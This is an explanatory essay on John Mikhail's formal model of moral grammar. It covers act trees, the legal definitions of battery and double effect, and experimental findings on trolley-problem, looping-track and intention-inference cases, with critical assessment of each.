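# John Mikhail's formal model of moral grammar and intuitive jurisprudence

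## The question behind the model and the comparison with grammar

Moral grammar is a hypothesis in cognitive science about how people judge harmful acts. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher at Georgetown University, holds that people unconsciously turn a description of an act into a structured mental representation. They then apply rules that resemble the law of homicide and of battery (intentional harmful or offensive contact with another person without consent or other justification). Mikhail gave the hypothesis its fullest formal statement in a 2009 chapter, *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, which he introduced by asking whether a computer could be programmed to judge cases of intentional harm and unreasonable risk and reach the same judgments that people reach by intuition.

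Mikhail thinks the answer should be yes on almost any view of moral judgment. If an unconscious computation produces the judgments, a programmer can in principle copy it. Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles and particular judgments fit together, need something close to the same program, because they have to pick out a set of judgments, state them as sentences and find procedures from which the sentences follow. Mikhail extends the point to psychologists who trace moral judgment to emotion or to rules of thumb. Before a story can alarm anyone, the hearer must work out who did what to whom, and a programmer would have to reproduce that appraisal too. This last step is the easiest to dispute, because a much cruder appraisal than the one Mikhail describes could be enough to set off an emotion.

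Mikhail developed the model through work in psychology, philosophy and law. In 1995–96 he was a visiting graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The first published trace of the model is a conference poster from MIT, *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998). His 2000 philosophy doctorate at Cornell, with the linguist Noam Chomsky among the advisors, examined the comparison between moral theory and grammar that the philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His 2002 law thesis at Stanford was about people's intuitive knowledge of the prohibition of battery and a few related principles. In 2007 Mikhail set out the research programme in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and the 2009 chapter presented the formal model in 74 pages. He reused that chapter's title, *Moral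 Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, for the sixth chapter of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (Mikhail, 2011). The later chapter opens with the nineteenth-century jurist Savigny's remark about the Roman lawyers that "they calculate with their notions". The model attempts to take that remark literally and apply it to people with no legal training.

### The comparison with language

A native speaker of English hears at once that "the big red balloon" is fine and "the red big balloon" is odd, but few speakers can state the rule that the odd phrase breaks. Chomsky explains this as tacit knowledge, a system of rules in the mind that speakers use without being able to inspect it. Linguists try to write the system down, using speakers' reactions to sentences as evidence.

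Rawls suggested that a theory of the moral sense might resemble a theory of grammar. According to *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (Martin, 2012), a thesis that rejects Mikhail's model but explains it clearly, Rawls began by observing that normal adults can judge a potentially unlimited number and variety of cases, although they have met only a limited number of actions and settings. A finite set of rules that combine could make this possible, but a stored list of verdicts could not.

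Mikhail and colleagues took over Chomsky's questions almost word for word, asking what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. The poster concentrates on the first question. On the second, they propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty, which is a separate and more disputed claim. The rest of the project depends on their distinction between operative principles, which produce a person's judgments, and express principles, which she cites when asked to justify them. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose account of moral development in stages relied heavily on the reasons people gave, had not sharply distinguished the two. If moral knowledge is like knowledge of grammar, the reasons people give are poor evidence of the rules they follow, just as a speaker's explanation of why "red big balloon" sounds odd is poor evidence of the rules of English.

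In the poster's three experiments, 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various courses of action were permissible. Some of the stories were "trolley problems", which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson had made famous. In Bystander, a runaway train is about to kill several men, and someone can throw a switch that turns it onto another track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, the only way to save the men is to throw a man into the train's path. Participants largely agreed in their verdicts, as did men and women, and the verdicts fitted the predictions that the experimenters had derived from act trees, which are diagrams of what an agent does in a single action. But the participants' justifications diverged widely, and they consistently failed to state the principles that would account for their answers. Many seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions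 were and by how a small change of wording could shift them.

The poster's one-page published abstract gives no percentages, so it supports only the general pattern. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, Mikhail (2017) gave a figure for the central contrast and credited it to the work of 1998 to 2002. Among 40 participants, the difference between verdicts on Bystander and Footbridge produced a chi-squared statistic of 29.0. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between story and verdict, where 1 would mean that the story determined every verdict. Few effects in psychology are so large, though 40 people is a small sample. One participant Mikhail quoted found it "very odd" to have answered differently when the end result was the same. Another wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." Hauser (2007),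 with Mikhail among the co-authors, later studied a larger group and similarly found that a majority of participants could not give a justification that accounted for their judgments.

The puzzlement counts against the view that people reach these verdicts by consciously applying a principle, since they could then report the principle. It does not show what causes the verdicts, because people would be puzzled whether the cause was an unconscious rule or a feeling with no rule behind it.

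To get from the puzzlement to a particular set of rules, Mikhail borrows a standard from linguistics called descriptive adequacy, which a theory meets when it yields the judgments people actually make. Martin divides this standard into three demands. The theory should account for more of the observed judgments than its rivals, predict new ones correctly, and correctly describe the mental system at work. The third demand goes well beyond what Mikhail's opening question requires of a computer. A program that stored the popular answer to every published trolley problem would match people's judgments, but it would not describe the mind. Martin notes that the case for the third demand rests largely on success with the other two. New cases therefore matter a good deal, because a correct set of rules would still predict people's judgments where the program had no stored answer.

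Mikhail also follows David Marr, who studied vision, on the order in which to do the work. Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system: what it computes, which representations and procedures it uses, and what physical material it is made of. Two pocket calculators can both add while using different internal codes and different chips, and someone who did not know what addition was would learn little by opening them up. Mikhail quotes Marr's warning against inferring procedures from findings about the brain before having a clear idea of what information the system must represent. For moral judgment, this means first finding the mapping from stories to verdicts and then looking for its basis in the brain. Students of moral judgment had mostly skipped the first step, and Martin reports that even the psychologist Joshua Greene, one of Mikhail's critics, concedes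 this.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff shares much of this outlook but doubts the comparison with grammar. In *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws* (Jackendoff, 2009), he calls Rawls's parallel "a bit shallow". He argues that people have a capacity for language so that they can communicate, and that their ability to tell good sentences from bad is a by-product. Moral judgment, in his view, is the point of having a moral capacity, because it helps people decide how to treat the person they have judged. Jackendoff prefers a comparison with intuitive geometry, which he takes from the psychologist John Macnamara. Just as people have a sense of physical space, whose basic units are objects, they have a sense of social space, whose basic units are persons and groups. He agrees that a theory of moral grammar is worth exploring, but wants it to form part of a wider theory of social understanding.

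Mikhail can fairly answer that the comparison concerns method, and that a judgment can be good evidence about the system that produced it whatever the system is for. If anything, Jackendoff's point helps him, since speakers rarely judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whereas the moral faculty routinely produces judgments about whether an act was wrong. But people care how others see them and whether their friends were in the right, so their moral verdicts are more open to interest and persuasion than their verdicts on word order. The answer also leaves a gap, because Jackendoff is thinking of judgments about persons and Mikhail's model produces judgments about acts. Explaining how people get from "that was forbidden" to avoiding the man who did it would need a further theory.

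Jackendoff also complains that research on trolley problems explores a single moral principle, "Don't hurt people". He follows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in counting harm as one of five moral concerns, along with fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Jackendoff argues that even the concern with harm depends on group membership, and he proposes an experiment in which the men on the track are foreign spies or the man on the other track is a relative. Mikhail and colleagues claimed only a "fragment of moral grammar", which makes the complaint much weaker, though it still applies to the word "universal" in their title. Mikhail could add that the distinction between means, ends and side effects is also used in areas far from physical harm, since he lists hearsay and the taxation of charitable gifts among the areas of law where the same analysis appears. However,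 this is evidence about trained lawyers, and the model is about people without legal training.

### What a story leaves out

Both people's failure to explain their verdicts and the content of the stories support the case for a hidden representation. In Bystander and Footbridge alike, the agent throws something (a switch in the first, a man in the second), one man dies and several live. Participants nevertheless give opposite verdicts, so they must be responding to some difference between the cases. The natural candidate is that in Footbridge the agent uses the man's body as a means of stopping the train, while in Bystander the man's death is a side effect of turning it.

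Either story can be told without the words "means", "side effect" or "battery", and without mentioning what the agent intends or whether the man consents to being thrown. Hearers assume that he does not consent, and their verdict would presumably change if he had volunteered. So the hearer's mind has to supply the properties on which the verdict seems to depend. Mikhail and colleagues use the terms of grammar to conclude that judgments of permissibility depend on how a person mentally represents an action, and that the surface of the description matters only so far as it affects that representation. This is how they explain the effect of small changes in wording, which they had chosen to evoke different representations.

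The argument is strong but limited. If intentions matter to these verdicts, hearers must infer them. But the argument doesn't establish how rich the inferred representation is or whether it uses legal categories, since a hearer who merely pictured two hands on a man's back would also have added something to the words.

### The layout of the model

Mikhail's proposal about what the mind supplies has five parts in a fixed order:

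description → conversion rules → structural description → deontic rules → verdict

The description is the story as the person hears it. Conversion rules turn it into a structural description, the mental representation of the act's timing, causes, effects, intentions and legal character. Mikhail draws this as an act tree, which he adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of action. Deontic rules, which mark acts as permissible, obligatory or forbidden, then apply to the structural description, not to the story itself, and yield the verdict. Two people with identical deontic rules can therefore disagree because they have understood the events differently, and an experimenter who sees only their verdicts cannot tell whether they disagree about the events or about right and wrong.

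Mikhail simplifies the task in three ways. First, the model covers only deontic knowledge, which the 1998 poster describes as one component of moral knowledge, and so leaves out questions such as whether the agent is a good person. Second, it describes the moral faculty in what Martin, quoting Mikhail, calls its "mature or steady state", leaving aside for now how a child reaches that state. Third, its data are what Rawls calls considered judgments, those in which a person's moral capacity is likely to show itself without distortion. Linguists similarly disregard slips of the tongue. This last simplification carries the most risk, because a theorist who may dismiss an awkward answer as a slip can protect any rule from refutation. To avoid this, the theorist must be able to identify slips on grounds independent of the rule being tested.

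The three deontic categories are not independent of one another. Write O(A) for "act A is obligatory", P(A) for "A is permissible", F(A) for "A is forbidden", and not-A for refraining from A. In standard deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, any one of the three is enough to define the others:

- F(A) holds exactly when O(not-A) holds: to forbid an act is to require people to refrain from it.
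- P(A) holds exactly when F(A) does not: an act is permissible if it is not forbidden.
- O(A) holds exactly when P(not-A) does not: an act is obligatory if one may not refrain from it.

If the rules never both require and forbid the same act, every obligatory act is also permissible. Many permissible acts are optional, though, so a person may do them or not.

These relations affect how much an experiment can reveal. A participant who says that throwing the man in Footbridge is impermissible is also saying that one must refrain from it. But a participant who says that throwing the switch in Bystander is permissible may think either that the bystander is free to choose or that he has a duty to act. To find out which, the experimenter has to ask whether he may leave the switch alone.

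## Two trolley cases worked through: from story to act tree to verdict

Mikhail opens the 2011 version of his formal model with the logician Gottlob Frege's demand that "every jump must be barred from our deductions". For a theory of moral judgment, this means writing down every step from story to verdict, including those so obvious that a hearer takes them without noticing. Bystander and Footbridge suit this exercise because they are alike in almost every respect but receive different verdicts.

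In both stories, five men are in the train's path and can't get off the track in time. The man on the side track in Bystander has his back turned, and the man on the bridge in Footbridge is heavy enough to stop the train. Each agent can either act, killing one man, or refrain, letting five die.

### Doing one thing by doing another

Mikhail's act trees grew out of Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), which examines how people do one thing by doing another. A chess player moves her hand, and by doing so she moves her queen, checkmates her opponent, and makes him miserable. Goldman counts these as four acts and says that each one generates the next. The first is a movement of the body, which he calls a basic act, since people do everything they do in the world by moving their bodies.

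"By" tells us nothing about the player's state of mind. Mikhail therefore distinguishes two kinds of link:

- Act A K-generates act B if the agent does B by doing A, and knows that doing A will bring B about.
- Act A I-generates act B if the agent does B by doing A, and does A in order to bring B about.

The player's move I-generates the checkmate. If she knows that her opponent is a bad loser, the move also K-generates his misery, and if she played to make him miserable, it I-generates his misery too. An agent's end is what she does the rest to achieve. A means is anything she intends as a step toward that end, and a side effect is anything she knowingly brings about without intending it.

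Lawyers often fail to distinguish knowledge from purpose. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the American law of civil wrongs, people intend whatever they are substantially certain will follow from their acts. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail 2013, published in *Ethics* the following year) shows the problem with an example from the legal philosopher John Finnis. A golfer is convinced that he cannot drive the ball across a pond, but tries as hard as he can. By the Restatement's definition he intends to lose the ball, even if he clears the water easily. Mikhail's test for purpose is whether the words "in order to" fit. The bystander turns the train in order to save the five, but few people would agree that he turns it in order to kill the man on the side track.

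### Five conversions

The conversion rules build the tree in five steps, and at each step the hearer's mind adds something that the story left out.

The temporal step puts the events in order. Mikhail dates each act from t(0), the moment when the agent throws the switch in Bystander or throws the man in Footbridge, and uses letters for intervals of unspecified length. In Bystander the five are safe as soon as the train leaves their track, and the train reaches the man on the side track later. In Footbridge the train hits the man before the five are safe. Since a cause cannot come after its effect, this order already rules out the collision in Bystander as a means of saving the five.

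The causal step breaks verbs into causes and effects. To kill a man is to do something that causes his death, and the hearer has to work out what was done. She isn't told that the train will strike the man on the side track, so she infers the collision. In Footbridge she also infers that throwing the man requires touching him.

The moral step comes next. It sorts effects into good and bad using only two rules: a person's death is a bad effect, and preventing a bad effect is a good one. Saving the five counts as good because it prevents their deaths, so the hearer needs no separate list of good deeds.

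Neither story specifies the agent's goal. The intentional step infers it using the good intention prior, the default assumption that someone whose act has both good and bad effects intends the good ones. Saving the five is therefore the agent's end in both cases. Whatever his plan requires to achieve that end is a means, and the other effects he foresees are side effects. The analysis depends heavily on this assumption, and the looping-track experiments discussed in the next section are directly relevant to it.

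Last, the deontic step finds the acts that fit the definitions of battery and homicide and labels them in the tree. The labels and times below come only from Mikhail's lecture slides.

 

In the finished trees, which Mikhail showed in his 2017 lecture, the agent does each indented thing by doing what stands above it.

Bystander:

- throws the switch, t(0)
  - turns the train, t(+n): means
    - prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n): end
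    - causes the train to hit the man, t(+n+o): side effect
      - commits battery, t(+n+o): side effect
        - commits homicide, t(+n+o+p): side effect

Footbridge:

- touches the man, committing battery, t(−m): means
  - throws the man, committing battery, t(0): means
    - causes the train to hit the man, committing battery, t(+n): means
      - prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n+o): end
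      - commits homicide, t(+n+p): side effect

Both trees contain a battery and a homicide, but the battery is in a different position in each. The bystander could save the five in the same way if the side track were empty, whereas the man on the bridge can save them only by putting a body in front of the train.

The homicide is a side effect in both trees. If the man thrown from the bridge survived the collision, the train would still stop, so the plan does not require his death. An agent can describe what he intends so narrowly that the description excludes the killing, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Mikhail avoids this problem by looking at the collision instead of the death. The plan requires the collision, which is a battery.

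### What counts as battery

The deontic step works only if the model contains a definition of battery. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail draws one from the first Restatement of Torts:

harmful battery = act + harmful or offensive intention + harmful contact + no consent + no privilege

"Act" here means only a voluntary bodily movement, not its results, so it corresponds to Goldman's basic act. "Privilege" means a legal justification such as self-defence. An intention to make offensive contact is enough, so a person who touches someone only to insult him, but injures him, can still commit harmful battery.

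"Contact" covers much more than direct touch. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, a case Mikhail discusses, a child pulled a chair away as an elderly woman was about to sit on it, and she hit the ground. The child touched neither the woman nor anything that struck her, yet the contact element was satisfied. Turning a train towards a man satisfies it too. Contact therefore cannot distinguish Bystander from Footbridge, so Mikhail splits harmful battery into a version with purpose, which the agent in Footbridge commits, and a version with knowledge only, which the bystander commits.

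Mikhail's early work used a shorter formula from the legal scholar William Prosser, which defines battery as contact with a person that is neither permitted nor privileged. Mikhail now concedes that this formula was incomplete. It left out harmfulness and did not make clear that the contact must result from a voluntary act rather than an omission.

These gaps matter because the model is supposed to run without a reader's common sense. Suppose the bystander leaves the switch alone and the train hits the five. They suffer contact they did not permit, and nothing in Prosser's formula alone would stop a program from charging him with five batteries. Adding harmfulness also changes the Footbridge tree. A hand on a man's back does him no harm, so the first battery in that tree, at t(−m), is at most an offensive one. The verdict does not change, because the collision is harmful and is still a means.

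The second Restatement defines harmful battery with only the act, the intention and the harmful contact. Mikhail argues that the law had not changed, because the drafters had moved consent and privilege to other sections as defences. This suggests a two-stage computation in which people first recognise a presumptive wrong and then look for something that excuses it.

### The rules and the two verdicts

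Mikhail's analysis of these cases relies mainly on four rules. One prohibits unjustified battery, and another prohibits unjustified homicide. A third, the rescue principle, forbids people to let others be harmed when they could prevent it without endangering themselves or breaking a more basic rule. Mikhail takes this principle from common morality, since the common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers.

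The remaining rule is the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to it. Mikhail turns this idea into four conditions that an otherwise forbidden act must all meet to be permissible.

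| Condition | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not intend the forbidden act as a means or an end | Met: battery and homicide are side effects | Not met: battery is a means |
| The agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones | Met | Not met: he intends the harmful collision |
| The good effects outweigh the bad | Met: five lives against one | Met: five lives against one |
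| No morally better alternative is available | Met, as the story is told | Met, as the story is told |

In Bystander, throwing the switch generates a battery and a homicide, so it is presumptively forbidden. But the rescue principle presumptively forbids leaving the switch alone, which is the same as presumptively requiring the bystander to throw it. Without a further rule, the model would both require and forbid the same act. The principle of double effect resolves this conflict. All four of its conditions are met, so the presumption against throwing the switch no longer holds and the act is permissible.

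Throwing the switch is permissible on either reading of the exception in the rescue principle, but whether it is also obligatory depends on which reading we choose. If a rescue that involves a battery always breaks a more basic rule, even when the battery is justified, the bystander may leave the switch alone. If a justified battery breaks no rule, he has to throw the switch.

In Footbridge the throw is presumptively forbidden for the same reasons, but the battery is a means, so double effect does not justify it and the prohibition stands. The rescue principle does not override the prohibition, because the only available rescue breaks a more basic rule. Under the model, the agent must therefore refrain, even though he would save as many people as the bystander.

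### Unreasonable risk

Outcomes in the trolley stories are certain, which is rarely true of the harms people worry about. For risky acts, Mikhail uses a calculus from a 1915 article on negligence by the law professor Henry Terry, who divided the comparison of an act's risk and utility into five variables. This comparison is familiar in American law. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence*, a law-review note, begins with the Restatement's definition of negligence as conduct whose risk outweighs what the law regards as its utility.

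He illustrated them with *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1871. Eckert saw a small child on the track in front of an approaching train. He ran out and got the child clear, but the train killed him. His widow sued, and the railroad argued that Eckert had been negligent about his own safety. The court sided with her, though it thought running such a risk merely to protect property would have been negligent.

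Neither Terry nor the court put figures on the case, so the numbers here are only illustrative:

| Terry's variable | In *Eckert* | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the risk | Chance that the train kills Eckert | 0.4 |
| Value of the principal object, the thing at risk | Eckert's life | 1 |
| Value of the collateral object, the thing pursued | The child's life | 1 |
| Utility of the risk | Chance that running out saves the child | 0.8 |
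| Necessity of the risk | Chance that the child would not have escaped anyway | 0.9 |

A risk is unreasonable when

magnitude × principal object > collateral object × utility × necessity

The left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and the right side is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so Eckert's risk was reasonable. Utility times necessity is the chance that his dash saves a child who would otherwise have died, provided that the 0.8 holds in those cases. If the child had been older and likely to jump clear, necessity might have been only 0.3. The right side would then fall to 0.24, and the same dash would be unreasonable. If he had run out for a suitcase, the value of the collateral object would be close to zero.

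The legal scholar Richard Wright argues that courts seldom mention a test that weighs total risk against total utility, and that the test almost never explains their decisions. Even Learned Hand, the judge most closely associated with it, mentioned it in only eleven opinions and did not use it to resolve the negligence issue in any of them. Wright thinks courts look instead to the parties' rights and the relationships between them.

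If he is right, Mikhail has weaker legal support for this part of the model than for the part about battery. The example also shows what the five variables miss. Suppose Eckert could have saved the child only by exposing a stranger, instead of himself, to the same 40 per cent chance of death. The arithmetic would be identical, but I doubt many people would find the two risks equally reasonable.

 

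The calculus also could not handle the trolley cases alone. With every probability set to 1, it compares one life with five, which makes throwing the man as acceptable as throwing the switch. Mikhail therefore holds that common morality applies the prohibition of purposeful harm first, and weighs good and bad effects only when the agent does not cause harm on purpose.

### What the theorist still supplies

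Frege's standard is strict, and several jumps in the reasoning remain. Most clearly, Terry's formula combines values and probabilities, but someone has to decide what a life is worth and how likely the child was to escape. Mikhail also leaves open how probable a harm must be before an agent counts as knowing that it will happen.

Much of the physical knowledge also comes from outside the rules. A program would need to be told that trains crush people, that throwing a man involves touching him, and that this man is heavy enough to stop a train. It would also need a way to select which of the agent's countless acts belong in the tree, since the bystander also warms the switch handle and disturbs the air. The story also stipulates whether a better alternative exists. The model has no rule for dealing with someone who rejects the story by asking why the bystander doesn't simply shout a warning.

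Consent is a partial exception. Mikhail infers a lack of consent from a principle of self-preservation, the presumption that people do not agree to be killed unless there is evidence that they have. But he leaves "voluntary" undefined, and "offensive" depends on the customs of the time and place.

The theorist's choices matter most at the intentional step. If the bystander had been hoping for a chance to kill the man on the side track, the movements and deaths would be the same, but the battery would move from a side branch of the act tree to the main one, which would change the verdict.

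## The looping track and the flooded cave: tests of how people assign intentions

Bystander and Footbridge differ in more than the position of the battery in their act trees. The agent in Footbridge also touches his victim and exposes him to a new danger, whereas the bystander redirects an existing one. Any of these differences could explain the opposite verdicts. To test whether the difference between means and side effect matters by itself, Mikhail needed two stories that differed in that respect and as few others as possible.

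Mikhail used two stories about a side track that loops back to the main line. In both, a man out walking sees a runaway train heading for five men and can throw a switch to turn it onto the loop for a while. The train will come round and hit the five anyway unless something heavy slows it down. In Ned's story, the heavy thing is a man standing on the loop with his back turned. In Oscar's story, it is an object, and the man happens to be standing in front of it.

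If the man had not been on the loop, Oscar's plan would still work because the train would hit the object, but Ned's would fail. The collision with the man is therefore a means in Ned's tree and a side effect in Oscar's. Yet both agents throw a switch that redirects an existing danger towards one man to save five, and neither touches anyone.

### Four verdicts

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put these stories and their own versions of Bystander and Footbridge on a public website. About 5,000 people answered, most of them American. The researchers compared only each visitor's first answer, so that one story could not influence the answer to the next. This left 2,646 answers for Bystander and Footbridge and 2,612 for the looping track.

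| Story | What the agent does | The collision with the man | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turns the train | Side effect | 89% |
| Oscar | Turns the train onto the loop | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned | Turns the train onto the loop | Means | 56% |
| Footbridge | Shoves the man off the bridge | Means | 11% |

The gap between Oscar and Ned is 16 percentage points, about a fifth of the 78-point gap between Bystander and Footbridge. On the scale where Mikhail's 40 earlier participants scored 0.85, the Bystander and Footbridge pair scores 0.78 and the Oscar and Ned pair only 0.17.

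The looping-track gap is small but hard to attribute to chance, because Hauser and colleagues found it in all 16 subgroups that were large enough to test. They had defined the subgroups by age, sex, religion, education and exposure to moral philosophy. The wording of the stories is a possible problem, since Ned's story calls the man a "heavy object" and Oscar's doesn't.

The other comparisons in the table are a larger problem for Mikhail. Approval falls by 45 points from Ned to Footbridge, although the agent uses a man as a means in both. It also falls by 17 points from Bystander to Oscar, although the collision is a side effect in both. Several things change at once in each comparison, so these drops can't be neatly divided among causes. Still, the drop from Ned to Footbridge, two cases that the principle of double effect treats alike, makes up more than half of the famous contrast between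 Bystander and Footbridge.

The model also forbids Ned to throw the switch, but 56 per cent of people allowed it. Mikhail could reply that these people share his rules but have built a different tree. Someone who doesn't notice the loop will treat Ned's case as another Bystander. There is some evidence that people change the facts. When Hauser and colleagues asked 597 people to explain why they had allowed the killing in Bystander and forbidden it in Footbridge, 267 either left the answer blank or added their own assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. But Mikhail's reply is only useful if researchers can identify a person's tree without relying on her verdict.

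Another awkward result is that only 5.8 per cent of people who judged both looping-track stories in one session gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues presume that the near-identical wording led people to repeat their first verdict. They therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and had either forbidden Ned's act or allowed Oscar's. Of the 207 who replied, on average 20 weeks after their first answer, 33 per cent allowed Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. That figure overstates how common the distinction is, because everyone in the group had already given one of those two verdicts.

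Hauser and colleagues could score the explanations of 23 of these people, and only three mentioned any factual difference between the stories. This fits Mikhail's view that people can't report their operative principles. The 5.8 per cent figure fits it less well, because Mikhail's data are supposed to be considered judgments, and a verdict reached with both cases in view is arguably more considered than a first reaction to one.

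### Inferring what the agent wants

The looping-track stories each describe a switch, a train, a man and what will hit what, but neither mentions an intention. If hearers respond to Ned's intention, they must have inferred it from the causes described. But perhaps they make no such inference and just dislike outcomes in which one man's body saves the others. These stories cannot distinguish the two explanations, because changing what the man's body does also changes what Ned must intend. A better test would keep the causes fixed and vary the intention.

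Levine, Mikhail and Leslie ran such a test in *Presumed Innocent?* (2018). They start from the problem that any act has many effects, and an observer has to work out which ones the agent intended. A student who raises her hand may signal that she knows the answer and also hit a classmate who has just stood up. Psychologists have found that infants expect agents to take the most efficient route to a goal. Infants who have watched a figure jump over a wall to reach an object look longer, a sign of surprise, if it makes the same jump after the wall is removed. But an observer cannot use efficiency to identify the intention in Bystander, because throwing the switch is an equally efficient way to save five men and to kill one.

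Mikhail's answer is the good intention prior, by which people assume that the goal is to save the five. To test it, Levine and colleagues gave 169 adults a version of Bystander in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Some read nothing about his purpose, some read that he wanted to save the five, and others that he wanted to kill the one. All then said whether the act was permissible and chose between two explanations of it, "to save" and "to kill".

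Participants might have inferred that the agent meant well because turning the train reduced the number of deaths. Someone who wanted people to die could have left the switch alone and let the train kill five. A second experiment, with 165 adults, therefore reversed the numbers, so the agent turned a train heading for one man onto a track with five people.

| What participants read about the purpose | Five saved, one killed: chose "to save" | Five saved, one killed: permissible | One saved, five killed: chose "to save" | One saved, five killed: permissible |
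|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| He wanted to save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| He wanted to kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

People who read nothing about the purpose answered almost exactly like those who read that it was good. In the first experiment, their choices of explanation were about 15 times as probable under the assumption that the two groups were alike as under the assumption that the uninformed group could answer in any proportion.

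The swapped version gave the more impressive result. Nearly everyone assumed that the agent was trying to save the one man, even though five others would die, but only 30 per cent thought he was allowed to. The model predicts this because the principle of double effect requires both a good intention and good effects that outweigh the bad.

The bottom row of the table fits the model less well. Under the model, Hank may not throw the switch in order to kill the man, yet 27 of the 55 people who read that this was his purpose called the act permissible. Some of them may not have believed what they read, since 18 of the 55 chose "to save" anyway. Even if all 18 were among the 27, at least nine people accepted that Hank wanted to kill the man and still called the act permissible. They may have thought that anyone may throw the switch, whatever his reasons, which is a respectable position in moral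 philosophy but not the one in Mikhail's model.

The experiments also don't show that the default is specifically moral. Both versions begin with a train heading toward someone, so a hearer could assume that the agent is responding to the emergency without thinking about good and bad. Levine and colleagues leave open whether the prior extends beyond morality. A useful next test would be a story in which neither effect removes an existing danger.

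Levine and colleagues also told 133 children, aged three to six, about a girl called Sally who puts up a gate. The gate stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but diverts it towards another child's cookie, which it eats. The experimenters asked whether Sally had made that child sad on purpose. Of the children who heard nothing about her purpose, 66 per cent said no, as did 60 per cent of those told that she wanted to protect the five cookies. Only 14 per cent of those told that she wanted the squirrel to eat the one cookie said no.

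The children's answers are noisier than the adults'. Even when they had heard Sally's purpose was good, 40 per cent said she had made the child sad on purpose, perhaps because they took "on purpose" to cover any harm she could foresee. Levine and colleagues conclude that the prior appears by age three, but the average child in the study was about four and a half. The study does not settle whether children learn the prior or are born with it. Most of the children came from stable homes in one New Jersey county, and the researchers suggest that children who see more deliberate harm might assume worse intentions.

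### The opposite assumption

Other research suggests a less charitable default. When people are unsure whether anyone caused an event, they more readily suspect an agent behind a bad outcome than a good one. *Means to an end* (2025), by psychologists at Northeastern University, examined the broader idea that people tend to assume somebody intended whatever happened. This idea comes from research on teleological thinking, the habit of explaining things by a purpose, as when someone says that germs exist to cause disease.

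The 291 participants read stories in which a character's intention did not match the outcome. In one, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it turns out to be poison. In another version, she believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar. If people infer intentions from outcomes, they should condemn the accidental poisoning and excuse the failed attempt.

The first experiment, with 157 students, used a short text about teleological thinking and some practice questions to encourage that kind of thinking. Instead, students who read the text accepted fewer false teleological statements than those who read something neutral. When they had time to think, they also made fewer moral judgments based on outcomes. But the text made no difference to how well they identified the agent's intention, which was the most important test of the hypothesis.

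In the second experiment, 134 adults judged the stories before or after rating teleological statements, and the order made no difference. People who accepted more of the statements tended to judge accidental harm less permissible, with a modest correlation of about 0.25. The researchers tested three other relationships and found no correlation. No one who read about an accident said the agent had meant the harm.

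So *Means to an end* offers little evidence that people generally treat consequences as intended, and the paper itself concludes much the same. But it doesn't directly test the good intention prior, because the coffee stories state what the woman believes, while Levine and colleagues wanted to know what people assume when a story doesn't state the purpose.

### Questions about the tree itself

The evidence so far concerns the agent's end. A full act tree also specifies the means, so it predicts which descriptions of the act people will accept. A person who has built Mikhail's trees for both cases should agree that the agent in Footbridge made the train hit the man in order to save the five, but reject the same sentence about the agent in Bystander.

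In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) turned predictions like these into a method. In their first study, they asked people about two classic dilemmas, and the answers supported the trees they had drawn in advance. Some results were surprising, and they explored these in three more studies. They applied the method to a less familiar case in a fifth study, and in a sixth they argued that it captures people's representations better than a rival approach does.

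Mikhail needs this kind of independent measure for Ned's case. If the people who allow Ned to throw the switch deny that he makes the train hit the man in order to save the five, their verdicts fit the model after all. If they agree that he does and still allow the act, the model is wrong about them. The test assumes that a person's answers to such questions fit together into one tree.

### The caver in the exit

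A case that Philippa Foot discussed in 1967 challenges that assumption. A party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the exit. The water is rising, and the others will drown unless they use their stick of dynamite to blow him out of the way. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to clear the exit and that his death was a side effect, because being blown to pieces is too close to being killed. This is the problem of closeness that arose in Footbridge.

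There are at least three ways to draw the tree:

- The death is a means: they set off the dynamite, kill the man, clear the exit and escape.
- The explosion of his body is a means, and his death is a side effect of it.
- Only clearing the exit is a means, and both the explosion of his body and his death are side effects.

Mikhail's rules forbid the act on the first two trees. On the second, the death is on a side branch, but blowing a man up is a harmful battery whether or not he dies, and here it is a means. They would permit it on the third tree, provided that enough people escape and have no better way out. So Mikhail needs a reason to rule out the third tree, but he does not have to decide whether the cavers intend the death.

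The conversion rules would need a further principle that puts what happens to the obstacle on the main branch, together with its removal. The looping-track test does not provide one. The plan fails if the man is not on Ned's track, but the party in the cave would need no plan if the man were not there, because he is the obstacle and not the tool.

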